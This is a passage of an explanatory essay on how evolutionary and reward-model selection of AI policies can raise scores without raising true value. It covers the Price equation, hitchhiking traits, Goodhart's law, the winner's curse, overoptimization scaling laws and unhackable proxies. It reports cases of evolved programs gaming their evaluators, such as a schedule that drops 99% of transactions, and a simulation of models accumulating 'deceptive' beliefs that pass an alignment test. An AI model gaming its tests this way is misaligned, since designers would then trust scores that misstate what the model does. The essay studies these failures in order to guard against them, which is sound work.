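When the two terms cancel, the mean of a trait stays constant even though selection is still acting on it, so a flat curve doesn't rule out selection on the trait. Checking for it requires a record of every parent, its offspring and the trait in both. In the information experiment, this took more than ten billion fitness evaluations for one run, although much of that computation went into estimating that particular trait.

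Animal breeders use a shortcut, the breeder's equation, for traits that offspring only partly inherit. Frank shows that the Price equation reduces to the breeder's equation under some extra assumptions.

$$R = S\,h^2$$

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population mean, h² is the heritable fraction of the trait's variation, and R is the change in the next generation's mean. If the parents average one point above the population mean and h² is 0.4, the offspring will average 0.4 points above it. A program that copies network weights exactly should preserve most traits, while a language model that rewrites each parent policy from scratch may preserve few.

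Rewriting can also help the designer, because a language model with the task description in its prompt may write a program with a higher true value than its parent for reasons unrelated to the score. The transmission term is then positive, and mean true value can rise even if the covariance is zero or slightly negative. But rewriting also introduces new exploits. Node 114's way of defeating the check began as a change between parent and copy, before selection could have spread it.

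### Hitchhiking

An unscored trait can spread because policies inherit it together with a scored one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Frank describes an extension of the equation, common in biology, that separates it from direct selection. Fitness is written as a straight-line function of a scored trait s and another trait z, where each slope β gives the effect of one trait with the other held constant. With exact copying, the change in z is then

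$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\beta_{z}\,\mathrm{Var}(z)+\beta_{s}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,z)$$

If z has no effect of its own on copying, β_z is zero and only hitchhiking remains. The trait then spreads if it is more common among policies that score well.

Suppose one of ten lander controllers acquires a braking rule that doubles its score, while the other nine score the same. Its program also has a line that writes a file to disk at every step. None of the others has this line, and it doesn't affect the landing. Selection in proportion to score doubles the controller's numbers relative to the others in each generation, so its share of the population goes from 10% to 18%, then to 31%, and reaches 93% after seven generations. By then nearly every controller writes files to disk, although the evaluator never rewarded doing so.

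A hitchhiking trait can also be useful. In the five-by-five grid example, each copy of policy 4 preserved good instructions that its route mostly bypassed, and crossover later produced policies that used them.

The soft robots shrank to a few cells because a bug in the simulator made shrinking itself raise their scores, so their small size was not a hitchhiker. The distinction matters for repair because crossover can separate a hitchhiker from the trait that carried it, for example by putting the braking rule into a program that doesn't write files. Crossover could not have given larger robots the scoring advantage that came from being small.

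Hitchhiking also helps explain how a policy with the wrong goal can win by accident. Suppose the landing pad is always at the centre of the map in training, and the first variant to brake well happens to steer for the centre instead of the pad. Its descendants will inherit both habits, so selection for braking will also spread centre-seeking through the population, although the two are unrelated.

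In a neural network, the traits can be the individual weights. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation to the parameters of learning algorithms. If fitness is scaled to average one, the mean of weight j changes through selection by

$$\Delta\bar\theta_j=\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_j,\theta_k)\,f_k$$

Here f_k is the slope of fitness on weight k with the other weights held constant. A weight with no effect on performance has a slope of zero, but its mean still changes if it covaries with weights that do have an effect. Frank derives gradient descent on a single network as a limiting case in which the population has narrowed to a point. With no inherited variation left, weights cannot covary, so this kind of hitchhiking occurs only in populations.

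### Why one round does not predict the next

The Price equation describes the change from one generation to the next. Applying it again requires the covariance in the new population, which selection has usually altered. The table shows mean true value in the earlier example over ten generations of exact copying. One column includes only the three policies without the exploit, and the other adds the exploit at 1% of the starting population.

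| Generation | Three policies | With 1% exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| 1 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 5.11 | 4.70 |
| 10 | 5.02 | 3.63 |

Even without the exploit, mean true value rises for two generations and then declines. At first, selection mostly removes policy 1, which has a true value of 4. Policy 3 then displaces policy 2, and true value drops from 6 towards 5. The covariance changes from positive to negative even though the scoring rule, the policies and their scores do not change.

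When the population includes the exploit, the early figures are nearly as encouraging. The exploit makes up 35% of the population by generation 10, and mean true value eventually approaches 1. The mean score rises in every generation in both columns. A designer who checked true value only once, after the first round, would have found an improvement and could easily have stopped checking.

Such reversals also occur in evolving programs. In a separate experiment, Mirmomeni and colleagues let the length of 1,400 Avida programs vary. Length brought no direct advantage, because the environment supplied energy in proportion to it. The programs first became shorter, which leaves fewer places for harmful mutations to occur, and later lengthened from time to time, which makes room for new functions. Fitness rose steadily. So the direction of selection on an unrewarded trait can change in a constant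 environment.

Some critics think this limitation makes the equation nearly worthless. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who warn that people using it can wrongly believe they have modelled a system when they have only restated its data. Other critics compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology, and had called it one years earlier. He replies that mathematics consists largely of such equivalences, some of them useful, and that any method needs more assumptions to predict further ahead.

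Both sides seem right about evolutionary training. The table could cover ten generations because the example specified every policy and allowed no mutation. In a real run, nobody knows which variants mutation will produce, so we can't use the equation to predict whether training will end well. But it does show that we can't infer a rise in true value from a rise in score alone.

### Eicher's simulation

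Going further requires specifying where new variation comes from. Eicher did this in a 2026 simulation of AI models that reproduce according to their results on an alignment test, which measures whether a model behaves as its developers want. An earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, gives detailed settings, and the calculations below assume that the 2026 simulation used the same ones.

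The simulation represents each AI model as a list of 50 "beliefs" from a pool of 3,000 and trains no real models. Each belief is a pair of numbers, an alignment signal (what the belief contributes to the test score) and a true value (what it would contribute in the world). Copying represents developers building on models that did well, for instance by fine-tuning them or reusing their training data.

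In the simplest version, each test question activates a random tenth of the beliefs. A model's score on a question is the average signal of the activated beliefs it holds, weighted toward those that respond more strongly. Its overall score F is the average over all questions. A softmax rule then uses these scores to set the probability that model i is the parent for each place in the next generation.

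$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}$$

The number β sets the selection pressure. At β = 5, a model that scores 0.1 more than another gets 1.6 times as many copies on average, and at β = 15 it gets 4.5 times as many. Populations of 300 models evolved for 100 generations, usually with 50 runs per setting.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, regardless of intent. In the basic version, signals and true values come from a joint normal distribution with zero means and correlation ρ, so ρ determines the initial share of deceptive beliefs.

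$$\text{deceptive share}=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

If the beliefs are rescaled to remove the correlation, they form a round cloud of points. The deceptive ones, which look good on the test but are harmful, fill a wedge whose angle shrinks from a right angle to zero as ρ rises from 0 to 1. They make up 25% of all beliefs when the signal carries no information about true value, 17% at ρ = 0.5, 10% at ρ = 0.8 and none at ρ = 1. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so at ρ = 0.8 about one in five of the beliefs that look good on the test is harmful.

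When children were exact copies of their parents, a higher ρ led to fewer deceptive beliefs at the end. Selection pressure mainly affected how quickly a population settled. Even at ρ = 0.8, the deceptive beliefs that became permanent varied between runs. Some of this variation is unavoidable because exact copying tends to fill the population with the descendants of one starting model. Across lists of 50 beliefs that average 10% deceptive, the deceptive share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so one run could easily end at 6% and another at 14%.

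A further set of runs drew beliefs from three clusters.

| Cluster | Mean signal | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 |

With the weight of the deceptive cluster set to 0.1, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 0.318. *Evolution of Alignment and Values* calls it troubling that populations with few deceptive beliefs at the outset end up with more. But the starting share here was higher than 0.1, because beliefs in the other clusters also count as deceptive if they have a positive signal and a negative true value. Values vary widely within each cluster, so about 31% of neutral beliefs and 8% of benign ones meet this definition. If the program rescales the cluster weights to add up to one, the starting share was already about 0.30.

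The small remaining rise also doesn't require selection for harmful beliefs. A filter that discarded every belief with a negative signal, regardless of its true value, would raise the share of deceptive beliefs from 0.30 to about 0.34, because deceptive beliefs have a positive signal by definition.

### Mutation in the simulation

When models are copied exactly, selection can only choose among the 300 that exist at the start. Eicher next added mutation, which replaced inherited beliefs with others at a rate of 1% in the published settings. At β = 15, the mean final score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, or 38% higher with mutation. In the runs with mutation, however, stronger selection slightly lowered the mean true value, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15.

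The direction of that result follows from the settings, which gave the benign and neutral clusters 30% of the beliefs each and the deceptive cluster 40%. Across that pool, the mean true value is −0.04 and the covariance between signal and true value is −0.021. The test can remove neutral beliefs, but it can't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones, since their signals have the same mean and spread. Removing all the neutral beliefs would leave benign and deceptive beliefs in a ratio of three to four, with a mean true value of −0.1. The simulated populations ended between that figure and the starting mean. If the pool had contained more benign beliefs than deceptive ones, the same selection could have raised true value.

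The runs show roughly how large the changes are, which the signs alone can't. A population can gain a lot on the test while its true value barely changes, and a designer might notice a collapse in true value sooner than a slow decline.

Eicher also tried questions that activate related beliefs together instead of a random selection. This made little difference without mutation, but with mutation the score reached 0.992. Eicher suggests that beliefs with weak signals spread by association with strong ones, as in genetic linkage. That is plausible, but beliefs already spread this way in every version, because a model passes on its whole list of beliefs without crossover. Each belief therefore depends on the success of the other 49 until a mutation replaces it.

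### Static, changing and improving tests

The final experiment compared ways of running the test, with 53 runs of each. The baseline used the same questions throughout, with no mutation. The changing test periodically added questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common. The improving test periodically raised the correlation between signal and true value. The combined version made both changes and added mutation. The table shows how each differed from the baseline at the end of the runs.

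| Arrangement | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Changing test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improving test | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Combined, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

The changing test lowered true value. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population until it adapts. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation. A question's score depends on the signals of the beliefs it activates, and deceptive beliefs have positive signals, so adding questions about them would reward the models that hold them. If so, asking more questions about a problem can make it worse when the evaluator still marks wrong answers as right.

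The improving test reduced the deceptive share by 0.044 but also lowered the score. Eicher treats the lower score as a drawback because developers compete on test results. But the score fell in steps as the evaluator improved, so at least part of the drop came from the evaluator giving lower marks to beliefs the population already held. A designer who wants true value should accept that kind of drop.

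Only the combined arrangement raised true value and reduced the deceptive share (by 0.087) without a significant loss of score. Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough and that the measures reinforce one another. The comparison can't establish this, because no run combined just mutation and the improving test. Without mutation, a population may have become nearly uniform by the time the evaluator improves, and the covariance term is zero when all models are alike. Mutation supplies new differences for the better evaluator to select on, so these two measures together might account for the whole gain.

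According to the published settings, the combined runs also used questions that covered a larger share of beliefs than those in the other runs, updated both the questions and the evaluator more often, and aimed for a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9. *Evolution of Alignment and Values* calls the improving correlation the most important contribution.

None of this is co-evolution, because nothing selects among rival tests. The simulation assumes that the evaluator can identify common deceptive beliefs and keep bringing its signals closer to true value, but a designer who could do that in practice would already have solved most of the problem.

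## Why stronger selection makes the winning score less trustworthy

The Price equation describes the mean of a population, but a designer usually uses only the policy with the highest score. If scores contain errors, the highest score tends to belong to a policy with a large positive error, so the winner is probably worse than its score indicates. This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

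An evaluator whose errors average zero across the population can still overrate the winning policy on average.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

Suppose the true values in a population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution.

$$\text{score}=\text{true value}+\text{error}$$

Half the variance in the scores then comes from true value, so a variant that scores s has an expected true value of s/2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. When both means are zero, it is

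$$\mathrm{E}[\text{true value}\mid\text{score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Keeping the best of a larger number of variants is a stronger form of selection. The table shows what to expect of the winner.

| Variants scored | Winning score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
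| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The winner's true value keeps rising with more variants, so stronger selection still helps a designer who only wants a better policy. But the gap between the winner's score and its true value doubles from 10 variants to 1,000. The winner is also usually not the best policy available, since the highest true value among 1,000 variants averages 3.2.

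The winner's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They call the one in the table regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the error in it. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

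*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example, the correction is to halve every score. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value but doesn't change which variant wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

The correction affects the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one variant scores 3 in a single episode and another averages 2 over sixteen episodes. If the error variance is 1 per episode, their expected true values are 1.5 and about 1.9, so the designer should prefer the lower scorer.

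A designer can also reduce the error by scoring fewer variants more thoroughly. The next table spends about 1,000 episodes in three different ways.

| Variants | Episodes each | Winning score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 250 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 62 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Running four episodes per variant produces the best policy here. Running sixteen produces a policy with about the same true value as running one, but with a far more accurate score. Extra episodes reduce only errors that come from luck. If the scoring rule overrates a behaviour, every episode repeats the error.

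### When one variant in a thousand is an exploit

Normally distributed errors never make stronger selection harmful, but extremal Goodhart can. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the population towards extreme scores, where the relationship between score and goal that held for ordinary policies breaks down. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this may happen because the score was only an approximation, accurate for the cases its makers had seen. This applies to a frozen judge that meets policies unlike its training examples. The underlying process may also change at extreme values, as it did in Feldt's aircraft simulator once the forces became too large to store.

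*Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply and results from weaker selection give little warning.

Suppose one new variant in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else but has a true value of 0, no better than average. The chance that N variants include at least one exploit is

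$$1-0.999^{N}$$

The other variants follow the same normal distributions as before, and the designer keeps the highest scorer.

| Variants scored | Chance of an exploit | True value if there were no exploits | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Expected true value peaks around 130 variants and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. With ten variants, a designer would almost never see the exploit and might reasonably conclude that the evaluator was sound.

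The chance of finding an exploit depends on how many variants the evaluator has scored since the run began. A population of 50 reaches 1,000 in twenty generations. If the selection rule always keeps the best score, the run can't lose an exploit once one has appeared, so the chance of ending with an exploit grows with every generation. The constant rate of one exploit per 1,000 variants is a simplification, because real variants resemble their parents, and a lineage that has come close to an exploit will probably find it sooner than a new one would.

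### Errors with heavy tails

The exploit in that example was a separate kind of variant. A single smooth distribution of errors can have a similar effect if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for a rule that keeps every variant whose score passes a threshold t. With V for true value and X for error, their result is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathrm{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathrm{E}[V]$$

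However high the score, then, the selected variants end up no better on average than variants picked at random. The theorem has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is "subexponential". When the sum of two independent errors is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large by itself.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, the ratio of P(V > t) to P(X > t) goes to zero even after multiplying it by t^p.

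How much we can learn about a policy from a very high score depends on how likely large errors are. If true value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 of each. If true value is still normal but the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size, an average policy with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a policy with a true value of 5 and an error of 5. A very high score is then evidence of an unusually large error and gives almost no information about the policy.

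Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected true value of the selected variants can grow without limit as selection strengthens. This happens if true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law with normal errors. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The two results for heavy tails are consistent because moderate selection usually improves true value, which must then fall as stronger selection returns it to the average.

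Even light-tailed errors can make strong selection fail if they depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. The evaluator makes normally distributed errors on mediocre variants, those with true values between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre variants with lucky errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0. It should be 1, because a variant at the top of the mediocre range needs the least luck, but stronger selection stops helping in either case.

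To see which case applies in practice, they examined two language reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. The scores of 16,000 generated answers looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extremely high scores found only small gains. This suggests that those models' errors are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The results don't show whether errors are also light-tailed in simulators or software tests, where a single bug can raise a score enormously.

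### Overoptimization curves

The first careful measurements of how true value changes as selection gets stronger also came from work on reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled the better of two answers, and smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of these labels. The smaller models were the imperfect evaluators, and the gold model's score counted as true value.

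One selection method they used was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the same as one round of selection in a population of n. They measured how far this shifts the distribution of answers by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original.

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d for the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

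$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since KL grows with the logarithm of n, the gain declines slowly as n increases. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the formula predicts that the gain would reach zero at around n = 50 billion. The formula came from data up to n = 1,000, and a later experiment with n up to 60,000 confirmed its predictions. For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better, with log d in place of the last d.

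If normally distributed errors were the only problem, gold scores would have kept rising, though more slowly than the evaluator's scores. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the downturn to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails, suspect instead that errors and true value are not independent. The features of an answer that cause a large error in the reward model may also be features that people dislike. These explanations are compatible, since answers unlike the training examples could be both overrated and bad.

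*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the downturn.

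Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection an evaluator can support, given the amount of data behind it. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The evaluator learns from M comparisons between pairs, and selection may shift the answers by a KL divergence of at most K. In the simplest case, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, the gain in true value can't exceed

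$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}$$

Once K passes log(1 + 2M), more selection can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. For best-of-n, this happens when n is about five times M. More data raises the ceiling very slowly, by only 37% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest evaluator, plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), but the square root fitted better for the two larger evaluators when the labels had no noise.

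A frozen judge in an evolutionary run has a fixed M, so on this account, past some point, further selection can only add error. But in all these experiments, the "true value" was another model's judgement. Any gap between that judgement and what people want would add further error.

### Proxies that can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for scores that can never mislead. They compare two reward functions, here the score and the true value, over a given set of policies. They call the pair hackable if the two functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties don't count as disagreements.

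Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight possible policies. The owner values each clean room at 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

That score is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic has a score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a lower average score, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

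Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Suppose one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. Following the best with some probability, and the worst otherwise, gives a continuous range of mixtures as that probability varies. Any other policy π matches one mixture on score and one on true value. If these mixtures differ, any mixture between them beats π on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both measures, which makes the rankings identical.

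The same conclusion holds for any set that includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Finite sets, however, always allow at least one unhackable pair that isn't trivial in this way.

An evolving population is finite, so its score might be unhackable in any one generation, but any new variant can make it hackable, as the robot that sometimes cleans the attic did. A lasting guarantee would have to cover every policy that mutation could produce. When mutation changes the weights of a neural network that sets action probabilities, that set of policies is probably close to the case where such a guarantee is impossible, even though limited numerical precision makes the set technically finite. A search over short deterministic programs has a better chance of a lasting guarantee. Even there, the theorem shows only that some unhackable pair exists, and the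 designer's score may not belong to one.

Few evaluators could pass this test, and failing it isn't necessarily harmful. In the example with normal errors, the score puts a quarter of all pairs of variants in the wrong order, yet stronger selection always raises true value. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and suggest looking for weaker conditions that hold with high probability or under limited optimisation.

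### Ten fixed episodes

The winner's curse also appears when the errors come from the choice of test cases. In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) had a language model evolve control programs for six standard tasks. Each generation produced up to 50 new programs, and a table kept the ten highest scorers so far. Every program was scored on its average reward over the same ten episodes. Farmer ran the whole search ten times per task and, after the ten generations of each search, tested each generation's winner on 100 episodes that had played no part in selection.

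The best program always stays in the table, so the winning search score can never fall. The table below gives the median winner's scores in the first and last generations.

| Task | Search score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 0 → 0 |
| MountainCar | −120 → −115 | −119 → −107 | −1 → −8 |
| Acrobot | −82 → −75 | −95 → −102 | 13 → 27 |
| LunarLander | −33 → 258 | −39 → 214 | 6 → 44 |
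| BipedalWalker | −40 → −8 | −39 → −8 | 0 → 0 |
| CarRacing | 226 → 775 | 207 → 692 | 19 → 83 |

In LunarLander and CarRacing, the results resemble the example with normal errors. The winners improved on the held-out episodes in all ten searches, while the gap between their search and held-out scores widened. Nearly 90% of the median gain carried over to new episodes, compared with about a third in the lander experiment of Hu and colleagues, who used five starting states. In MountainCar, the winners scored better on the held-out episodes than on the search episodes. The ten search episodes may have been harder than average, so the size of a gap depends partly on which episodes the designer picked.

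In Acrobot, a program swings a two-part pendulum until its tip passes a certain height, and loses a point for every step this takes. The median search score rose from −82.00 to −74.55. On held-out episodes, however, the median change within a search was −6.38, and six of the ten searches got worse. Chance could easily produce six out of ten, and the p-value after correction for multiple tests is 1. The search score therefore rose without any detectable improvement on held-out episodes, though the data don't show that evolution made the programs worse.

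Farmer suggests specialisation to the ten episodes as a possible cause but leaves the question open. The formula for normal errors is one reason to expect it late in a search. The first Acrobot winners were already good, so the leading programs probably differed little in true value. If the variance in their true values had fallen to a tenth of the error variance, only 9% of any apparent advantage would be real.

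Held-out scores also fell partway through searches that ended well. In all ten LunarLander searches, at least one generation's winner had a search score at least as high as the previous winner's but did worse on new episodes.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Evolutionary search with a language model can give quite different results each time, so researchers often start several runs and report the best. This adds another round of selection on the same score. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. The systems were EvoX, OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and AdaEvolve, and all used the same language model and evaluators. The researchers then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs up to 40.

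Scores vary between runs, so the expected best score rises with the number of runs even if the method stays the same. It rises faster for methods whose results vary more, so adding runs can change how methods rank. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last when each system had one run, scoring 1.19 thousandths to OpenEvolve's 1.33 and AdaEvolve's 1.50. With 40 runs each, EvoX came first with 1.82, compared with 1.52 for OpenEvolve and 1.59 for AdaEvolve.

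Cloudcast's evaluator is deterministic, so the best score from 40 runs accurately measures how well that program performs on the test. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it for the result of a typical run. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting scores across the whole range of runs and iterations.

More runs also mean more chances to find an exploit. In another task, programs had to put 100 database transactions in order so that they finished quickly. The score was

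$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+\text{time to finish}}$$

The evaluator checked schedules for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, finished in 227 time units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction out of each 100, finished in 46 time units and scored 21,277. The formula increases the reward for such tricks because each further unit of time saved adds more to the score than the one before.

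Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. A researcher who picked runs at random from those 40 would have had a 5% chance of seeing it with one run, 15% with three and 44% with ten. Oved and colleagues note that papers usually report one run and sometimes up to three, so a flaw like this could easily go unnoticed.

The exploit also distorts the results for single runs. AdaEvolve's average was 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

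## Which policies different selection rules keep

AdaEvolve's one-transaction schedule scored almost five times as much as EvoX's best program. Some selection rules give a policy with such a large lead nearly all the copies, while others use only the ranking of the scores. With the evaluator fixed, the choice of rule affects how fast an exploit spreads and what survives alongside it.

### Five policies under three rules

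Suppose a population contains five policies, and the program draws five parents from it with replacement. One policy exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Another, a slow starter, scores only 2 now, but after many mutations its descendants could reach 15 without exploiting the evaluator.

Score-proportional selection is the rule from the grid example. A binary tournament picks two policies at random (possibly the same one twice) and takes the higher scorer. Truncation keeps only the highest-scoring policies, here the top two, and draws from them with equal probability. The last three columns give the expected number of exact copies.

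| Policy | Score | True value | Proportional | Tournament | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 10 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Good policy | 8 | 8 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary policy | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weak policy | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Slow starter | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three rules leave the expected mean true value at 4.0, where it started. The mean score rises from 6.0 to 7.3 under score-proportional selection, 7.6 under the tournament and 9.0 under truncation, so truncation would look best to a designer who saw only the scores.

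Truncation treats the good policy and the exploit equally for only one round. There is an 81% chance that the new population contains at least two copies of the exploit, in which case they take both top places in the next round and the good policy disappears.

Only score-proportional selection depends on the size of the exploit's lead. If the exploit scored 1,000 instead of 10, it would fill 4.9 of the five places on average, while the other two columns would stay the same. A designer who suspects that a bug could produce enormous scores therefore has a reason to select on ranks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), which evolves coding agents, chooses parents by rank instead of absolute score, and it computes the ranks by fitting a statistical model to the results of pairwise comparisons. Ranking limits how fast an exploit spreads but still places it first.

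### Elitism and stored scores

Elitism copies one or more of the highest scorers into the next generation unchanged, so bad luck in the draws can't eliminate them. As *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) points out, the best policy can then disappear only if a new one outscores it. The next table gives each policy's chance of leaving no copies after one generation, with and without one of the five places reserved for the top scorer.

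| Rule | Exploit | Good policy | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 13% | 21% | 71% |
| Proportional with elitism | 0% | 29% | 76% |
| Tournament | 11% | 19% | 82% |
| Tournament with elitism | 0% | 27% | 85% |
| Truncation | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Truncation with elitism | 0% | 6% | 100% |

Elitism protects the exploit but puts the good policy at greater risk, because it leaves only four places for the draws. Reserving two places would protect both. But *evortran* (2025), a paper on a software package for genetic algorithms, warns that too many elites can make a population converge too early and leave much of the search space unexplored.

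A lucky score gets the same protection if the program stores it. Suppose a lander controller that averages 170 points in the long run happens to average 240 over its ten test episodes. If scores have a standard error of 30 points, about one such controller in a hundred will score 240 or more. A better controller, with a long-run average of 200, has a 9% chance of beating the stored 240. If the program scores both again and compares the new results, the better controller scores higher 76% of the time.

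Scoring again doesn't remove an exploit that works every time, such as GenProg's empty list.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that search methods selected agent scaffolds, programs that arrange several language-model calls to solve a problem, partly for lucky scores. The methods chose scaffolds for competition mathematics by their accuracy over three evaluations of a validation set. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, validation accuracy was lower for every method. On the test problems, all of the chosen scaffolds did worse than a hand-designed one that takes a majority vote among several answers. One of the methods just sampled programs independently and kept the best, so selecting on noisy scores was enough to inflate the winner's score, even without inheritance.

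Repeated scoring can also do harm. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed an algorithm that keeps one string of n bits, mutates it, and replaces it if the mutant scores at least as well. A string's score is the number of ones before its first zero, but noise sometimes flips a random bit just before scoring. They proved that if the algorithm stores the old string's score, it finds the best string in time proportional to n² even when noise affects half of all evaluations. Their bound in that case is about 6n² steps for mutations that flip one bit. Earlier work had shown that if the algorithm instead rescores the old string at every comparison, far weaker noise makes the time grow faster than any power of n. With rescoring, a noisy flip near the start gives a good string a very low score for one comparison,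 and a much worse mutant can then replace it.

When the algorithm stores scores, an inflated score does no lasting harm once mutation produces a string whose true score is that high. In this problem, such a string is always one bit away from the one that received the inflated score. But an exploit may score higher than is possible without exploiting the evaluator, and then nothing corrects its score.

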